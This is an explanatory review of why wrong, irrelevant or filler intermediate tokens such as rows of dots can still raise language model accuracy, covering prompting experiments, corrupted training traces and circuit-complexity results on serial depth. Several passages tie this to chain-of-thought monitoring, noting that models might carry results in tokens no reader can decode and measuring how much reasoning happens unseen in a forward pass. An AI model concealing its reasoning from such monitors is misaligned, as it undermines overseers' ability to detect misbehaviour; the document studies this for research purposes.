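# Why corrupted or meaningless intermediate tokens still improve model performance

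## What is being explained, and the candidate explanations

A language model is a program that continues a text by predicting one small piece at a time. Most models answer hard questions better if they first write out some working. The text a model writes between the question and its final answer is called the chain of thought (CoT), and developers now train many models to produce pages of it. The obvious explanation for the benefit is that writing down each step of a solution makes the next step easier. But researchers have replaced correct working with text that is wrong, taken from another problem, scrambled, or empty of content, and in many of these experiments some or all of the benefit remained.

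Two experiments show the puzzle. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained small models to find paths through mazes, using search records from other mazes. These models solved new mazes about as often as models trained on the correct records. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had Anthropic's chat model Claude Opus 4.5 answer competition mathematics problems without written working. The model got more of them right when a row of dots separated the problem from the answer.

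*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, recommends that developers monitor the text models write before answering, looking for signs of an intent to misbehave. If that text can improve performance even when it is wrong or meaningless, anyone who relies on reading it needs to know how it helps.

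### How results travel inside a model

A model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks. Nearly all leading models are transformers, which have a fixed stack of layers, from a handful in toy models to close to a hundred in some large ones. Each token enters at the bottom as a list of numbers, and each layer computes a new list from the one below it. The list at one token position after one layer is called a hidden state. Layers also contain attention, which lets one position draw on the hidden states of earlier positions but not later ones. The top layer's output at the last position gives a probability for every possible next token. One run through the stack is called a forward pass. It yields the next token, which the model adds to the text before running the stack again.

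*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses a grid, with token positions from left to right and layers from bottom to top, to examine how much work a model can do without writing anything down. Information moves up from layer to layer and right through attention, but not down. A result that first appears in the top layer therefore comes too late for the lower layers to use, at that position or any later one.

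Writing a token gets around this limit. The top layer's output determines which token the model writes, and that token enters the bottom layer at the next position, where every layer can process it. Korbak and colleagues describe CoT as working memory because it is the only way for information to get from later layers back to earlier ones. Each token carries little information, since the model reduces thousands of numbers to one choice from a vocabulary, but the model can send information this way at every token.

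Filler tokens cannot carry information by that route. They are fixed tokens, such as dots or "1 2 3", so the next input is the same regardless of what the top layer has computed. They can still help because they come after the question. The model can use the hidden states at each dot to compute something from the question, and the position that produces the answer can collect the results through attention. A reply to readers on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, gives this explanation.

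As a simplification, suppose the model has L layers and each layer performs one step of a task.

- If the model answers at once, its longest chain of dependent steps is L.
- With n dots before the answer, the longest chain is still L, but the model has n more positions at which to work side by side.
- With n tokens of its own writing, each of which carries one result forward, the chain can reach about (n + 1) × L.

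The serial depth of a computation is the length of its longest chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before. Written tokens can increase this depth, whereas dots only allow more computation in parallel.

Whether width helps depends on the task. Checking whether any two numbers in a long list add up to a hundred breaks into many small sums that can be done at the same time. A treasure hunt in which each clue gives the location of the next can't be split up this way. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) make the same distinction in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*: dots suit work that can run in parallel, but not work in which a later step depends on the result of an earlier one.

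A model trained on other mazes' search records is a harder case. It writes a new record for each maze instead of receiving a fixed string, and it picks every token with a full forward pass. The record is wrong as a search of that maze, but its tokens can still vary with the maze, so they could carry results back to the bottom layer in a form no reader would recognise. Korbak and colleagues allow for this, noting that models might use tokens with meanings people cannot decode. Only a fixed filler string rules out such hidden information by design.

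### Four kinds of corruption

A trace is a particular sequence of intermediate tokens that the model generated or was trained on. Experimenters alter traces at different stages, and the stage determines whose text is in the model's context when it answers.

| Corruption | What the experimenter changes | Who writes the tokens the model finally answers from |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong demonstrations | Worked examples in the prompt, ahead of the real question | The model, with the wrong examples still in view |
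| Swapped or shuffled traces in training | The traces from which the model learns | The model, in the manner it learned |
| Edits to a finished trace | The working for this very question, after the model has written it | The model first, then the experimenter; the model again if it may continue |
| Filler tokens | The gap between question and answer | Usually the experimenter, sometimes the model |

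A demonstration is a worked example placed in the prompt before the real question. A model given an incorrect demonstration still writes its own steps, which may be sound. Experiments with incorrect demonstrations therefore show what a model picks up from an example, but not whether it can base an answer on incorrect steps of its own.

Researchers corrupt training traces in two main ways. Swapping pairs a problem and its correct answer with a well-formed trace from a different problem. Shuffling puts a trace's lines, words or tokens in random order. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses both on artificial school mathematics problems for which a program can check every step. Both kinds of trace are called "corrupted", but they differ greatly in this paper, because the shuffled traces keep the names and values of the problem at hand while the swapped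 traces contain those of another problem.

The program also lets them measure trace validity separately from whether the final answer is right. A trace is valid if it is a correct derivation for the problem it accompanies, but an invalid trace can still be useful.

In both the maze study and this one, the final answers in the training data stay correct, so the model always has a correct target to learn from. *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) varies the correctness of traces and answers separately. (SFT, supervised fine-tuning, is further training on example responses.) Its training sets pair wrong traces with right answers, right traces with wrong answers, and wrong traces with wrong answers.

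Experiments that edit a finished trace are hard to interpret for a different reason. In *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026) let a model reason normally, then delete, mask or shuffle parts of what it wrote and ask the same model for the answer. Because the model has already done its reasoning before the edits, if it still answers correctly we learn what it needs to extract an answer from the trace, but fairly little about what it needed to work the answer out.

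How the filler is supplied also matters. Greenblatt put it in the user's message. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) mostly placed it at the start of the model's reply. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) also asked a model to write the filler itself, which it did in most but not all attempts. Baherwani and colleagues warn that self-written filler introduces selection effects, because the attempts in which a model complies may differ from the rest.

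### Five explanations

Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, offer a neutral way to state the effect. For a task prompt T there may be some added text A such that

P(the model solves T, given T + A) > P(the model solves T, given T alone)

and training may teach a model to produce such text for itself, whether or not a person can make sense of it. They present this as a speculative direction for research. It describes the effect without explaining it, because the inequality is silent on why A helps. Five answers are in play, and more than one may be true of the same experiment.

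The explanation that follows most directly from the architecture is extra computation, which the arithmetic above separates into parallel and serial forms. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, contrast the "wider" parallel computation that filler allows with the deeper sequential computation of CoT. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, treat filler as a restricted form of CoT in which a blank symbol replaces every token the model would have chosen. If added parallel work is the cause, dots should help when they come between the question and the answer but not when they come before the question, because a position cannot use information from later positions. If added serial steps are the cause, the model must be able to choose its tokens, so replacing each one with a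 dot should eliminate the gain on treasure-hunt problems, however many dots there are.

Format priming is the explanation that intermediate tokens help by cueing a way of answering, whatever their content. A worked example may show a model that the question calls for careful arithmetic and a bare number at the end, even if the example's own sums are wrong. Filler might help in the same way. Greenblatt's prompt told the model that the filler was there to give it extra space to process the problem, and an instruction like that might change how a model answers with or without any filler. Baherwani and colleagues accept that filler may act as a procedural cue. They also note that inserting tokens changes positions and attention patterns, so they do not attribute the gain to extra computation alone. Priming differs from the other explanations because a cue needs no access to the question. An experimenter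 can block attention from the filler to everything before it, and if the gain survives, computation on the question at those positions cannot be its source.

A distributional effect, in which traces help through their form or their likeness to the model's own text rather than through their correctness, is possible only where a model has trained on traces. Valmeekam and colleagues favour a version of this explanation for their mazes, arguing that the traces help because they are consistent. This version predicts that training on a mixture of correct and swapped traces should produce a worse model than training on swapped traces alone, even though the mixture contains more correct traces. They did see such a dip, but they inferred the explanation from it, so the dip supports the explanation less strongly than if they had predicted it in advance. The explanation also does not extend easily to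 a finished chat model given a row of dots in a prompt.

The most deflationary explanation is that the corrupted text still contains the answer, or the parts from which the answer follows. If the lines of a finished solution are shuffled, every number is still there, including the final result, so the model only has to find it. If this explanation is right, the kind of corruption should matter more than the amount. Blanking out the digits in a mathematical trace should hurt performance badly, while reordering its lines should hurt it little. Traces swapped in from other problems are the natural control, since they keep only generic information about the type of problem.

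The last candidate is repair, in which the model corrects the damage or ignores the damaged text and solves the problem again. Chen and colleagues designed their experiments to address this possibility. In one condition, the model may write freely after the altered trace. In the other, they append an opening such as "Thus, the answer is", which forces an immediate answer. If repair explains the results, damage should reduce performance only a little in the free condition and much more in the forced one. There is also evidence that models do not simply ignore their traces. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) reports that hints inserted into the reasoning often made models leave out an element that their answers otherwise almost always contained.

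### Better than what?

The claim that corrupted traces still help is incomplete unless it names a baseline. A no-trace baseline is a model that answers directly, either because it is prompted to do so (the no-CoT setting) or because it was trained only on questions and answers. Comparing against it tests whether the corrupted text helps at all. A correct-trace baseline has correct working in place of the corrupted text, and comparing against it shows how much correctness adds. A corrupted trace can easily beat the no-trace baseline and lose to the correct-trace one, in which case the tokens help and their content also matters.

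Extra computation, format priming and distributional effects could explain why a model does better with a corrupted trace than with none. Repair could explain only why it does nearly as well as with a correct trace. A model that discards a damaged trace and starts again should do just as well with no trace, if it is equally free to write. Information that survives the corruption could explain either result.

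A high score after training on swapped traces is evidence that the traces helped only if models trained without traces score lower. In the maze study, models trained on swapped traces did far better than models trained on solutions alone, and about as well as models trained on correct traces. In Puduppully and colleagues' study of school mathematics, models trained on swapped traces also answered most problems of familiar length correctly, but a model trained without traces did slightly better. The swapped traces therefore contributed nothing to the high score, which reflected how many of the problems were short and easy.

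Filler experiments show that empty tokens can improve performance over a no-CoT baseline, but not that they can replace written reasoning. Baherwani and colleagues report that the gain from filler is much smaller than the gain from ordinary CoT on the same problems.

Each baseline also has to be built carefully. Baherwani and colleagues remove the filler from the demonstrations as well as from the question, because demonstrations with filler would not match a question without it. When an experiment edits a trace, deleting the trace does not create a no-trace baseline if the model can still write freely, because it will write a new one. In training experiments, the no-trace comparison is always inexact, because a model trained without traces learns from fewer tokens per example and has fewer token positions to draw on when it answers, whatever those tokens mean. A correct-trace baseline removes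 most of these differences, though even the length of a trace can reveal how hard a problem is. Puduppully and colleagues therefore trained another model on traces swapped in from other problems, with the same number of operations as the correct traces, to test whether matching the length made the swapped traces more useful.

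## Prompts whose worked examples are wrong

The first experiments with corrupted reasoning changed only the prompt. Language models tend to copy the form of examples in the prompt, so a model shown solved problems with bare answers usually gives a bare answer. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, wrote eight demonstrations that included the working. They tested them on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems that most of the later studies also use. The largest version of Google's PaLM model solved 17.9% of the problems with demonstrations that left out the working and 56.9% with demonstrations that included it. Small models gained little or nothing, and many did worse, because they wrote fluent but illogical steps.

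Wei and colleagues then tested which part of the demonstrations mattered by changing them in three ways. They used another Google model, LaMDA, which scored 6.5% without intermediate steps and 14.3% with them.

- With only an equation before each answer, LaMDA scored 5.4%.
- With a row of dots before each answer, as many as the equation had characters, it scored 6.4%.
- With the full working placed after the answer, it scored 6.1%.

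The equations failed on GSM8K because its problems are hard to turn into a single equation. On two easier sets of word problems, equations alone produced most of the gain. The dots were an early test of whether extra computation helps. They did not improve LaMDA's performance, but Greenblatt's result with Claude Opus 4.5 shows that this doesn't hold for every later model.

In the third variant, the prompt still contained all of the sound reasoning, but LaMDA answered before writing any reasoning of its own, and the gain disappeared. The pattern was clearer on a task in which the model must track whether a coin is still heads up after several people may have flipped it. LaMDA got 99.6% right with ordinary demonstrations and about 50%, which is chance, with either the dots or the reasoning placed after the answer. So the demonstrations helped by changing what the model wrote before it answered,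 since having good reasoning in the prompt was not enough.

### Early evidence that correctness matters little

A month later, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested whether demonstrations need to be correct. They used classification and multiple-choice tasks, such as judging whether a review is positive, and each demonstration paired an input with a label and no reasoning. They replaced the correct labels with ones chosen at random from each task's options. Across six models, each run with two methods of prediction, performance fell by 0 to 5 percentage points.

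Other changes to the demonstrations lowered performance more. Replacing the inputs with random sentences from elsewhere lowered it by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. When the models predicted labels directly, using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points. When the demonstrations no longer paired inputs with labels, the models did about as poorly as with no demonstrations. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations mainly show what the inputs look like, which answers are possible and the format in which the two are paired.

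In one exception, a model lost nearly 14 points on a set of financial news phrases. Min and colleagues also acknowledge later work in which systematically reversed labels did substantial harm. Their models wrote nothing between question and answer, so the study supports format priming for labels but doesn't test reasoning.

Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh (2022), in *Text and Patterns*, applied the method to demonstrations that include working. A mid-sized PaLM model solved 10.1% of GSM8K problems when it answered directly and 27.4% when it was given correct demonstrations. It still solved 24.4% when the demonstrations contained false equations, such as 5 + 3 = 7. The score was 21.5% when the equations were deleted and 10.0%, about the same as answering directly, when only the equations were kept. When the working named different people and objects from the question (cookies where the question had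 toys), the score was 16.6%.

Wrong content did lower accuracy on one of Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh's tasks, which asks whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible. The working names the athlete's sport and the sport the action belongs to, and the answer is yes if they match. When they put wrong sports into the working, accuracy fell from 93.7% to 46.0%, far below the 71.1% the model reached by answering directly. They suggest that the change confused the model about the task. That seems right, because the task is solved by comparing the two sports, and an example whose working contradicts its answer illustrates a different rule. A word problem with a false sum still shows the method for solving it. Wrong content is therefore harmless only when the model can still tell from the rest of the example what it should do.

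### One demonstration in three versions

False sums are a mild kind of corruption. In *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) rewrote the working by hand so that almost no valid reasoning remained, and compared the result with working that was unrelated to the question. One of their eight arithmetic demonstrations asks how many chocolates are left if Leah has 32, her sister has 42, and they eat 35 between them.

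- In the sound version, 32 + 42 = 74 chocolates in total, and 74 − 35 = 39 remain. The answer is 39.
- In the version with invalid logic, the sister has 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah. Then 10 + 35 = 45, and 45 − 6 = 39 remain. The answer is 39. (Nothing in the question explains the 6.)
- In the irrelevant version, Patricia wants to donate 19 inches of her hair and keep 31, so she needs 19 + 31 = 50. She has 29, so she must grow 50 − 29 = 21 more. The answer is 21.

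The arithmetic in the irrelevant version is correct, but it has nothing to do with Leah. Wang and colleagues changed all eight demonstrations in the same way and gave them to four models. These were OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and its successor text-davinci-003, PaLM, and Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM with further training that included worked solutions to arithmetic problems. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K problems each model answered correctly.

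| Demonstrations | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 | PaLM | Flan-PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 | 15.2 | 15.0 | 21.8 |
| Sound working | 48.5 | 54.5 | 37.0 | 63.8 |
| Invalid logic | 39.5 | 51.5 | 31.8 | 64.4 |
| Irrelevant working | 11.0 | 16.2 | 16.4 | 64.5 |

Demonstrations with invalid logic keep most of the gain in every model, while those with irrelevant working lose all or nearly all of it in the first three. Wang and colleagues report that invalid logic retains "over 80-90%" of the performance with sound demonstrations, but that figure includes what a model can do without any working. text-davinci-002 kept about 73% of the improvement over answers only. That is a large share for eight examples with invalid logic, though the loss of about a quarter shows that valid logic helped this model.

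The irrelevant demonstrations differ from the invalid ones in a second way: they also end in the wrong answer to the question. Intermediate versions help separate the effects of the two differences. When the working kept Leah's chocolates but changed the numbers, so that the answer was again 21, text-davinci-002 scored 27.5%. When it kept the numbers but changed the story to Patricia's hair, so that the answer was the correct 39, the model scored 32.8%. Wrong answers alone therefore can't account for the drop to 11.0%. Order also mattered, since the model scored 23.1% when both the numbers and the sentences were scrambled. Breaking the logic harmed this model less than any of the other ways Wang and colleagues damaged the working.

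Flan-PaLM is the clearest case of format priming in these experiments. Its score tripled whether the demonstrations were sound, illogical or irrelevant to the question. The model could already solve this kind of problem step by step, and apparently needed only a cue to do so.

Critics objected that these results came from a few fairly easy tasks. Schaeffer, Pistunova and colleagues responded in *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) by testing OpenAI's Codex on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 tasks on which earlier models had scored below the average human rater. They wrote three illogical demonstrations for each task, all ending in the correct answer. On average, Codex did best with logical demonstrations, slightly worse with illogical ones, and worst with demonstrations that gave only the answer, although the ranking varied considerably between tasks.

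"Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains" reports that published prompts for at least three of the tasks contained mistakes even before they were deliberately made illogical for the experiment. One multiplied −61 by −3 and got 123 instead of 183. Researchers had therefore unknowingly been measuring the benefits of chain-of-thought prompting with partly invalid reasoning.

These prompts still contained some useful information. The illogical demonstration for evaluating true-or-false expressions includes the claim that English doesn't permit multiple negatives, but it begins with a correct reminder of the order of operations. The invalid arithmetic demonstrations likewise begin by restating the facts of the question. A model could learn from such a prompt to start from the given facts and work towards the quantity in question, which is more guidance than an instruction just to write something first.

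### The reasoning that the models wrote

The models mostly did not imitate the bad examples, so their results do not show that reasoning can be useful without being valid. Whether researchers can detect imitation depends on how they score the text between question and answer.

Wang and colleagues examined the model's working most closely, comparing the numbers in it with the intermediate numbers a solver has to derive, which they took from GSM8K's annotated solutions. Their measure, F1, is high only if the working includes most of the needed numbers and few others. For text-davinci-002, it was 48.3 after sound demonstrations and 43.9 after invalid ones. Because a correct number could still appear in a senseless sentence, they also read 20 outputs from each condition and found that wherever the number was right, the step around it was right too. When the model reached the correct answer after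 invalid demonstrations, it almost always used valid steps.

The two prompts also led to the same kinds of error. Their outcomes differed on 196 of the 800 test problems, and on 62 of those the model answered correctly with the invalid demonstrations but not with the sound ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model failed the task if we read the invalid demonstrations literally, as a request for invalid reasoning.

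The text immediately before the answer was therefore sound. So the result supports format priming as an explanation of how *demonstrations* work, but it gives no reason to think that the model's own trace could be meaningless without hurting performance.

The limited evidence on that point suggests the opposite. After the irrelevant demonstrations, text-davinci-002 did follow the example. In 15 of the 20 outputs that Wang and colleagues read, it wrote about something other than the question, often stock subjects such as cats and dogs or passengers and buses. Its F1 dropped to 11.9, and its accuracy fell below what it achieved without writing out any reasoning. Writing out reasoning stopped helping when that reasoning was no longer about the problem, though the sample of outputs is small and the mismatched answers in the prompt may have contributed to the drop.

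The other studies are less conclusive. Schaeffer and colleagues scored only whether the final answer exactly matched the correct one, so their averages don't show whether Codex reasoned well or wrote nonsense and still answered correctly. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh also relied mainly on final answers, though they discuss sample outputs. Wei and colleagues read 50 LaMDA solutions that reached the correct answer and found sound reasoning in all but two, but the prompts for those 50 contained sound demonstrations.

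### Newer models need the examples less

The 2022 models had to be prompted to show their working. Most current ones do so unasked, which changes what a wrong demonstration can test. In *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested more recent open models, mainly Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Meta's Llama 3 families, on GSM8K and on harder competition problems. Every prompt told the model to reason step by step. Adding correct demonstrations did not reliably improve the stronger models' performance, even when the demonstrations came from DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to write long reasoning. Some weaker or older models, such as Llama 2, still improved.

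Cheng and colleagues also corrupted the demonstrations by replacing half of the tokens with "XXX", shuffling all the words, or replacing every word with "XXX". Accuracy barely changed in most settings. The larger Qwen models did as well with no demonstrations, so there was little benefit for the corruption to remove. The 2022 results looked similar, but text-davinci-002 did much better with invalid demonstrations than with answers only, so the invalid demonstrations had helped.

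Part of the apparent benefit of demonstrations in newer models came from a grading error. Common test software took the last number in a response as the answer. Models without demonstrations had been told to put their answer in a box, but they sometimes wrote other numbers after it, so the software could grade the wrong number. Demonstrations taught models to end with the answer. After Cheng and colleagues corrected the software, prompts without demonstrations scored higher than prompts with them.

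Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, found an extreme case in which worked examples taught a model where to put its answer rather than how to do arithmetic. With one demonstration from the GSM8K training set, Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.0% if the grader accepted only a number in the data set's own notation, and 86.9% if the researchers asked the model to state its final answer separately. With sixteen demonstrations, the strict score rose to 81.1% while the other score fell to 84.5%. This trivial kind of format priming is a reason to distrust comparisons that depend on strict answer formats. It probably doesn't explain the result of Schaeffer and colleagues, who checked that Codex gave an answer almost every time under each kind of prompt.

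Correct demonstrations can lower a model's accuracy. Mathstral, a small model specialised in mathematics, solved 83.8% of GSM8K problems when Pushkin and colleagues gave it only the question, but at most 74.2% when they added human-written examples. With the model's own correct solutions as examples, it solved 83.6%. The human-written examples were also correct, so the difference was due to style. Pushkin and colleagues attribute the loss to the distraction of imitating an unfamiliar style while solving the problem.

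Their general-purpose model, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 67.3% when given only the question. Human-written demonstrations raised this to 80.3% at best, and opening the model's reply with "Let's think step by step" raised it to 81.4%. The phrase contains no worked problem, yet it helped at least as much as examples with full solutions.

Neither study tested demonstrations on models that learned through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful outputs) to write pages of reasoning before they answer. Cheng and colleagues used DeepSeek-R1 only as a source of examples and leave open what role demonstrations should play for such models. The trend from Flan-PaLM to Mathstral suggests that these models would depend even less on a cue to reason, and that a wrong example would matter mainly if it misled them about the task, as the mismatched sports misled PaLM.

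## What mathematics says extra tokens can add

A row of dots did not improve LaMDA's performance, but a similar row improved Claude Opus 4.5's. We can mathematically limit what dots could add to any transformer, but we can't predict this way which models will benefit from dots.

The number of layers limits how many steps a model can compute in sequence, because each step uses one layer and a result can only return to the first layer as a written token. In a model with 60 layers, 100 filler dots add 6,000 hidden states, but the longest path from question to answer is still 60 steps. With 100 written tokens that carry results, the longest path is 6,060 steps.

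Each filler token, such as a dot, adds a position from which the model can attend to the whole question. Without filler, only the last position can do that, because each token of the question can draw only on the tokens before it. London and Kanade point out that "extra serial computation", a phrase sometimes used to describe filler, fits written tokens that carry results but not fixed filler.

### A task that needs depth and a task that needs width

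Suppose five objects stand in the order ABCDE, and a model must work out their final order after a long list of rearrangements. It can't just count how often each rearrangement occurs, because their sequence affects the result. Swapping the first two objects and then the second and third gives BCADE, while doing the same swaps in reverse gives CABDE.

The obvious method applies one rearrangement at a time. A faster one merges neighbouring rearrangements into pairs, then merges the pairs, and so on, which takes 10 rounds for a list of 1,024 and 20 rounds for a list of about a million. Dots could provide room to do all the merging within a round at once, but they can't provide another round, and the number of rounds keeps growing with the list while the number of layers stays fixed. A model that writes down the current order after each rearrangement avoids the problem, since each new token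 requires only one more rearrangement. (For four objects or fewer, mathematicians know shortcuts that need only a fixed number of rounds.)

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, trained small transformers on this task. Without CoT, accuracy mostly stayed near 20%, the rate expected from guessing one of five objects. Because a CoT also gives a model more to learn from, they trained other models to predict the same intermediate results at the question's token positions, without writing them out. Only the models with CoT solved the task well. Adding numbers modulo 7 can be done in parallel, and on that task shallow models trained with the intermediate results as labels did well without CoT on lists of moderate length.

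A search for combinations, by contrast, needs many independent checks but few sequential rounds. To find out whether any three of 100 numbers add up to zero, a model could check all 161,700 triples. Each check takes two additions and a comparison, and no check depends on another. The number of rounds hardly changes for a longer list, but the number of checks grows with the cube of its length. Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* that attention compares positions in pairs, which caps a transformer's parallel work at roughly the square of the input length. Extra positions raise that cap, which is why Pfau and colleagues chose a puzzle of this kind for their experiments with dots.

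### Circuits as a measure of difficulty

Researchers prove general results about transformers by comparing them with Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple gates that turn input bits into an output bit. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from input to output. Three classes of problem matter here, and all three limit circuits to polynomial size, meaning that the number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length.

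- **AC0** contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve with AND, OR and NOT gates, where an AND or OR gate may take any number of inputs. Such circuits can check whether any item in a long list has some property, but they can't count. They can't even tell whether the number of 1s in the input is odd, a problem known as parity.
- **TC0** also has fixed depth but adds gates that detect whether at least a given number of their inputs are 1. These circuits can count, add long lists of numbers and multiply.
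- **NC1** allows gates with at most two inputs, and the depth may grow with the logarithm of the input length. The pairing method puts the rearrangement task in this class.

TC0 contains everything in AC0 and more, and NC1 contains everything in TC0. Li and colleagues make the standard assumption that NC1 is strictly larger than TC0. In 1986, David Barrington proved that every problem in NC1 can be recast as a rearrangement task. Under that assumption, therefore, no circuit of fixed depth and polynomial size can solve the rearrangement task for lists of every length, even with counting gates.

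### What blank and written tokens make possible

The results for transformers depend on the precision and width assumed for the model. Precision is the number of bits in each number the model computes with, and width is how many numbers make up a hidden state. Either may stay constant or grow with the length of the input. With logarithmic precision, each number has about enough bits to write down the index of a position.

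Merrill and Sabharwal studied written tokens in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) and later studied blank tokens in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*. Li and colleagues also studied written tokens. The table lists the main theorems, all for models with a fixed number of layers. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

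| Tokens before the answer | What the model can solve | Precision | Width and other assumptions | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in AC0 | Constant | Width up to polynomial | Li and colleagues |
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Logarithmic, numbers without exponents | Width up to polynomial | Li and colleagues |
| Polynomially many blanks | Exactly AC0 | Constant | Logarithmic width | London and Kanade |
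| Polynomially many blanks | Exactly TC0 | Logarithmic | Logarithmic width | London and Kanade |
| Polynomially many blanks | Exactly TC0 | Logarithmic | One model for all input lengths, idealised attention, modified normalisation | *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* |
| T written tokens, T polynomial | Everything that circuits with T gates can solve | Constant | Logarithmic width, different weights allowed for each input length | Li and colleagues |
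| Written tokens in proportion to the input | All regular languages, and some more | Logarithmic | One model for all input lengths, idealised attention, modified normalisation | Merrill and Sabharwal |
| Polynomially many written tokens | Exactly P | Logarithmic | As in the row above | Merrill and Sabharwal |

In idealised attention, each attention head divides its attention equally among the highest-scoring positions and ignores the rest. In their theorems on written tokens, Merrill and Sabharwal also assume that a position cannot attend to itself. Regular languages are the patterns that a machine with a fixed number of internal states can recognise by reading left to right. They include the rearrangement task, for which the machine needs 120 states, one for each order of five objects.

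Li and colleagues' proof for written tokens shows how CoT gets around the limit on depth. The model evaluates a circuit one gate at a time, writing each gate's value as a token, 0 or 1. Attention fetches the gate's two input values from earlier in the text, and the rest of the layer computes the new value. Because the model writes each value back into the input, computation for the next gate can start again at the first layer. The proof requires each token to carry a result, but the trace doesn't have to be readable, and it would look like a meaningless string of bits to anyone without a diagram of the circuit.

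A short trace adds little. Li and colleagues show that a model that writes a logarithmic number of tokens stays within AC0 or TC0, depending on its precision. If a model writes log₂ n bits, there are only n possible traces, so a circuit can try them all at once and keep the one the model would write. Under slightly different assumptions, Merrill and Sabharwal show that such models can solve only problems that a computer can solve with logarithmic memory. They found no concrete reasoning problem for which so few steps would help.

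In the proofs about blank tokens, each position does a different piece of the work in parallel. London and Kanade use one blank for each gate of a circuit and one for each wire, and two transformer layers carry out one layer of the circuit. In *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, each blank stands for one way of filling in the variables of a logical formula. A formula about three positions in an input of n tokens needs n³ blanks, or a million when n is 100. Experimenters usually insert far fewer blanks than that, so the theorem doesn't show that their models could solve every problem in TC0.

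It is also harder to prove that blanks are necessary than that they are sufficient. For constant precision and logarithmic width, London and Kanade prove that models without blanks cannot solve some problems in AC0. A circuit whose size is at most some fixed power of the input length can imitate any such model, but some AC0 problems require larger circuits. This proof allows unrelated weights for each input length. To prove a strict gain for families of models that a simple procedure can construct, they needed a fixed number of layers and more than polynomially many blanks. They could not prove a strict gain for logarithmic precision, because mathematicians lacked methods for showing that a problem requires large TC0 circuits.

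Wider hidden states can replace blanks. Li and colleagues show that a model with logarithmic precision can solve everything in TC0 with no extra tokens if its width may grow polynomially. Svete and colleagues find that once a model has enough blanks, neither the type of attention nor extra width changes what it can solve, as long as each hidden state has enough bits to identify its position. Precision still determines whether the limit is AC0 or TC0, and more layers still help. A model of fixed depth stays within TC0 with any polynomial number of blanks. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026), an overview of the field, reports that essentially all known results place transformers without CoT inside TC0.

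### How deep real models are

Circuit classes describe what happens as inputs grow without limit, so we can't use them to measure how much unwritten reasoning a particular model can do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed measuring this with opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of operations that passes through no point a person could interpret. They treat every token an ordinary language model writes as interpretable, so for such a model the measure covers a single forward pass.

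Layers are a poor unit of depth because it is unclear what counts as a layer in a new design. Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure depth in elementary operations instead. Adding or multiplying two numbers adds one unit of depth, as does applying a function to a single number. Summing n numbers adds about log₂ n units, since a network can add many pairs at the same time. A toy network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output has a depth of 9, with 2 units from the first hidden layer, 4 from the second and 3 from the output.

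Strictly, the measure is the depth of the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function as the model. Finding that circuit is generally intractable, so the published figures are upper bounds. For Google's open Gemma 3 models at their longest inputs, the bounds range from 4,490 for the smallest model (1 billion parameters) to 11,662 for the largest (27 billion).

These figures allow a more exact statement about dots. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the bound with T tokens in the context is

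11,322 + 20 × log₂ T.

Counted in individual additions, the model's depth rises from 11,522 to 11,542 when 1,024 dots are added to a question of 1,024 tokens, an increase of less than 0.2%. It rises because attention has to add up values from twice as many positions. The increase is negligible compared with the more than a thousand further passes through the whole stack that 1,024 written tokens allow.

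*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) counts any function of two 32-bit values as a single operation, which lowers the bound for the smallest Gemma 3 model to 1,954. By this count, no open model that reasons in CoT exceeds 17,000. Depth has grown slowly, roughly with the fourth root of the number of parameters a model uses per token. Companies don't publish the depth of their closed models, but OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of its current frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

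A large figure doesn't always mean a large capacity for reasoning. In DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open model, 12,200 units come from a repeated normalisation step that handles only 16 numbers at a time. Sheffield and colleagues consider this a flaw in their definition because such a step could not support dangerous reasoning.

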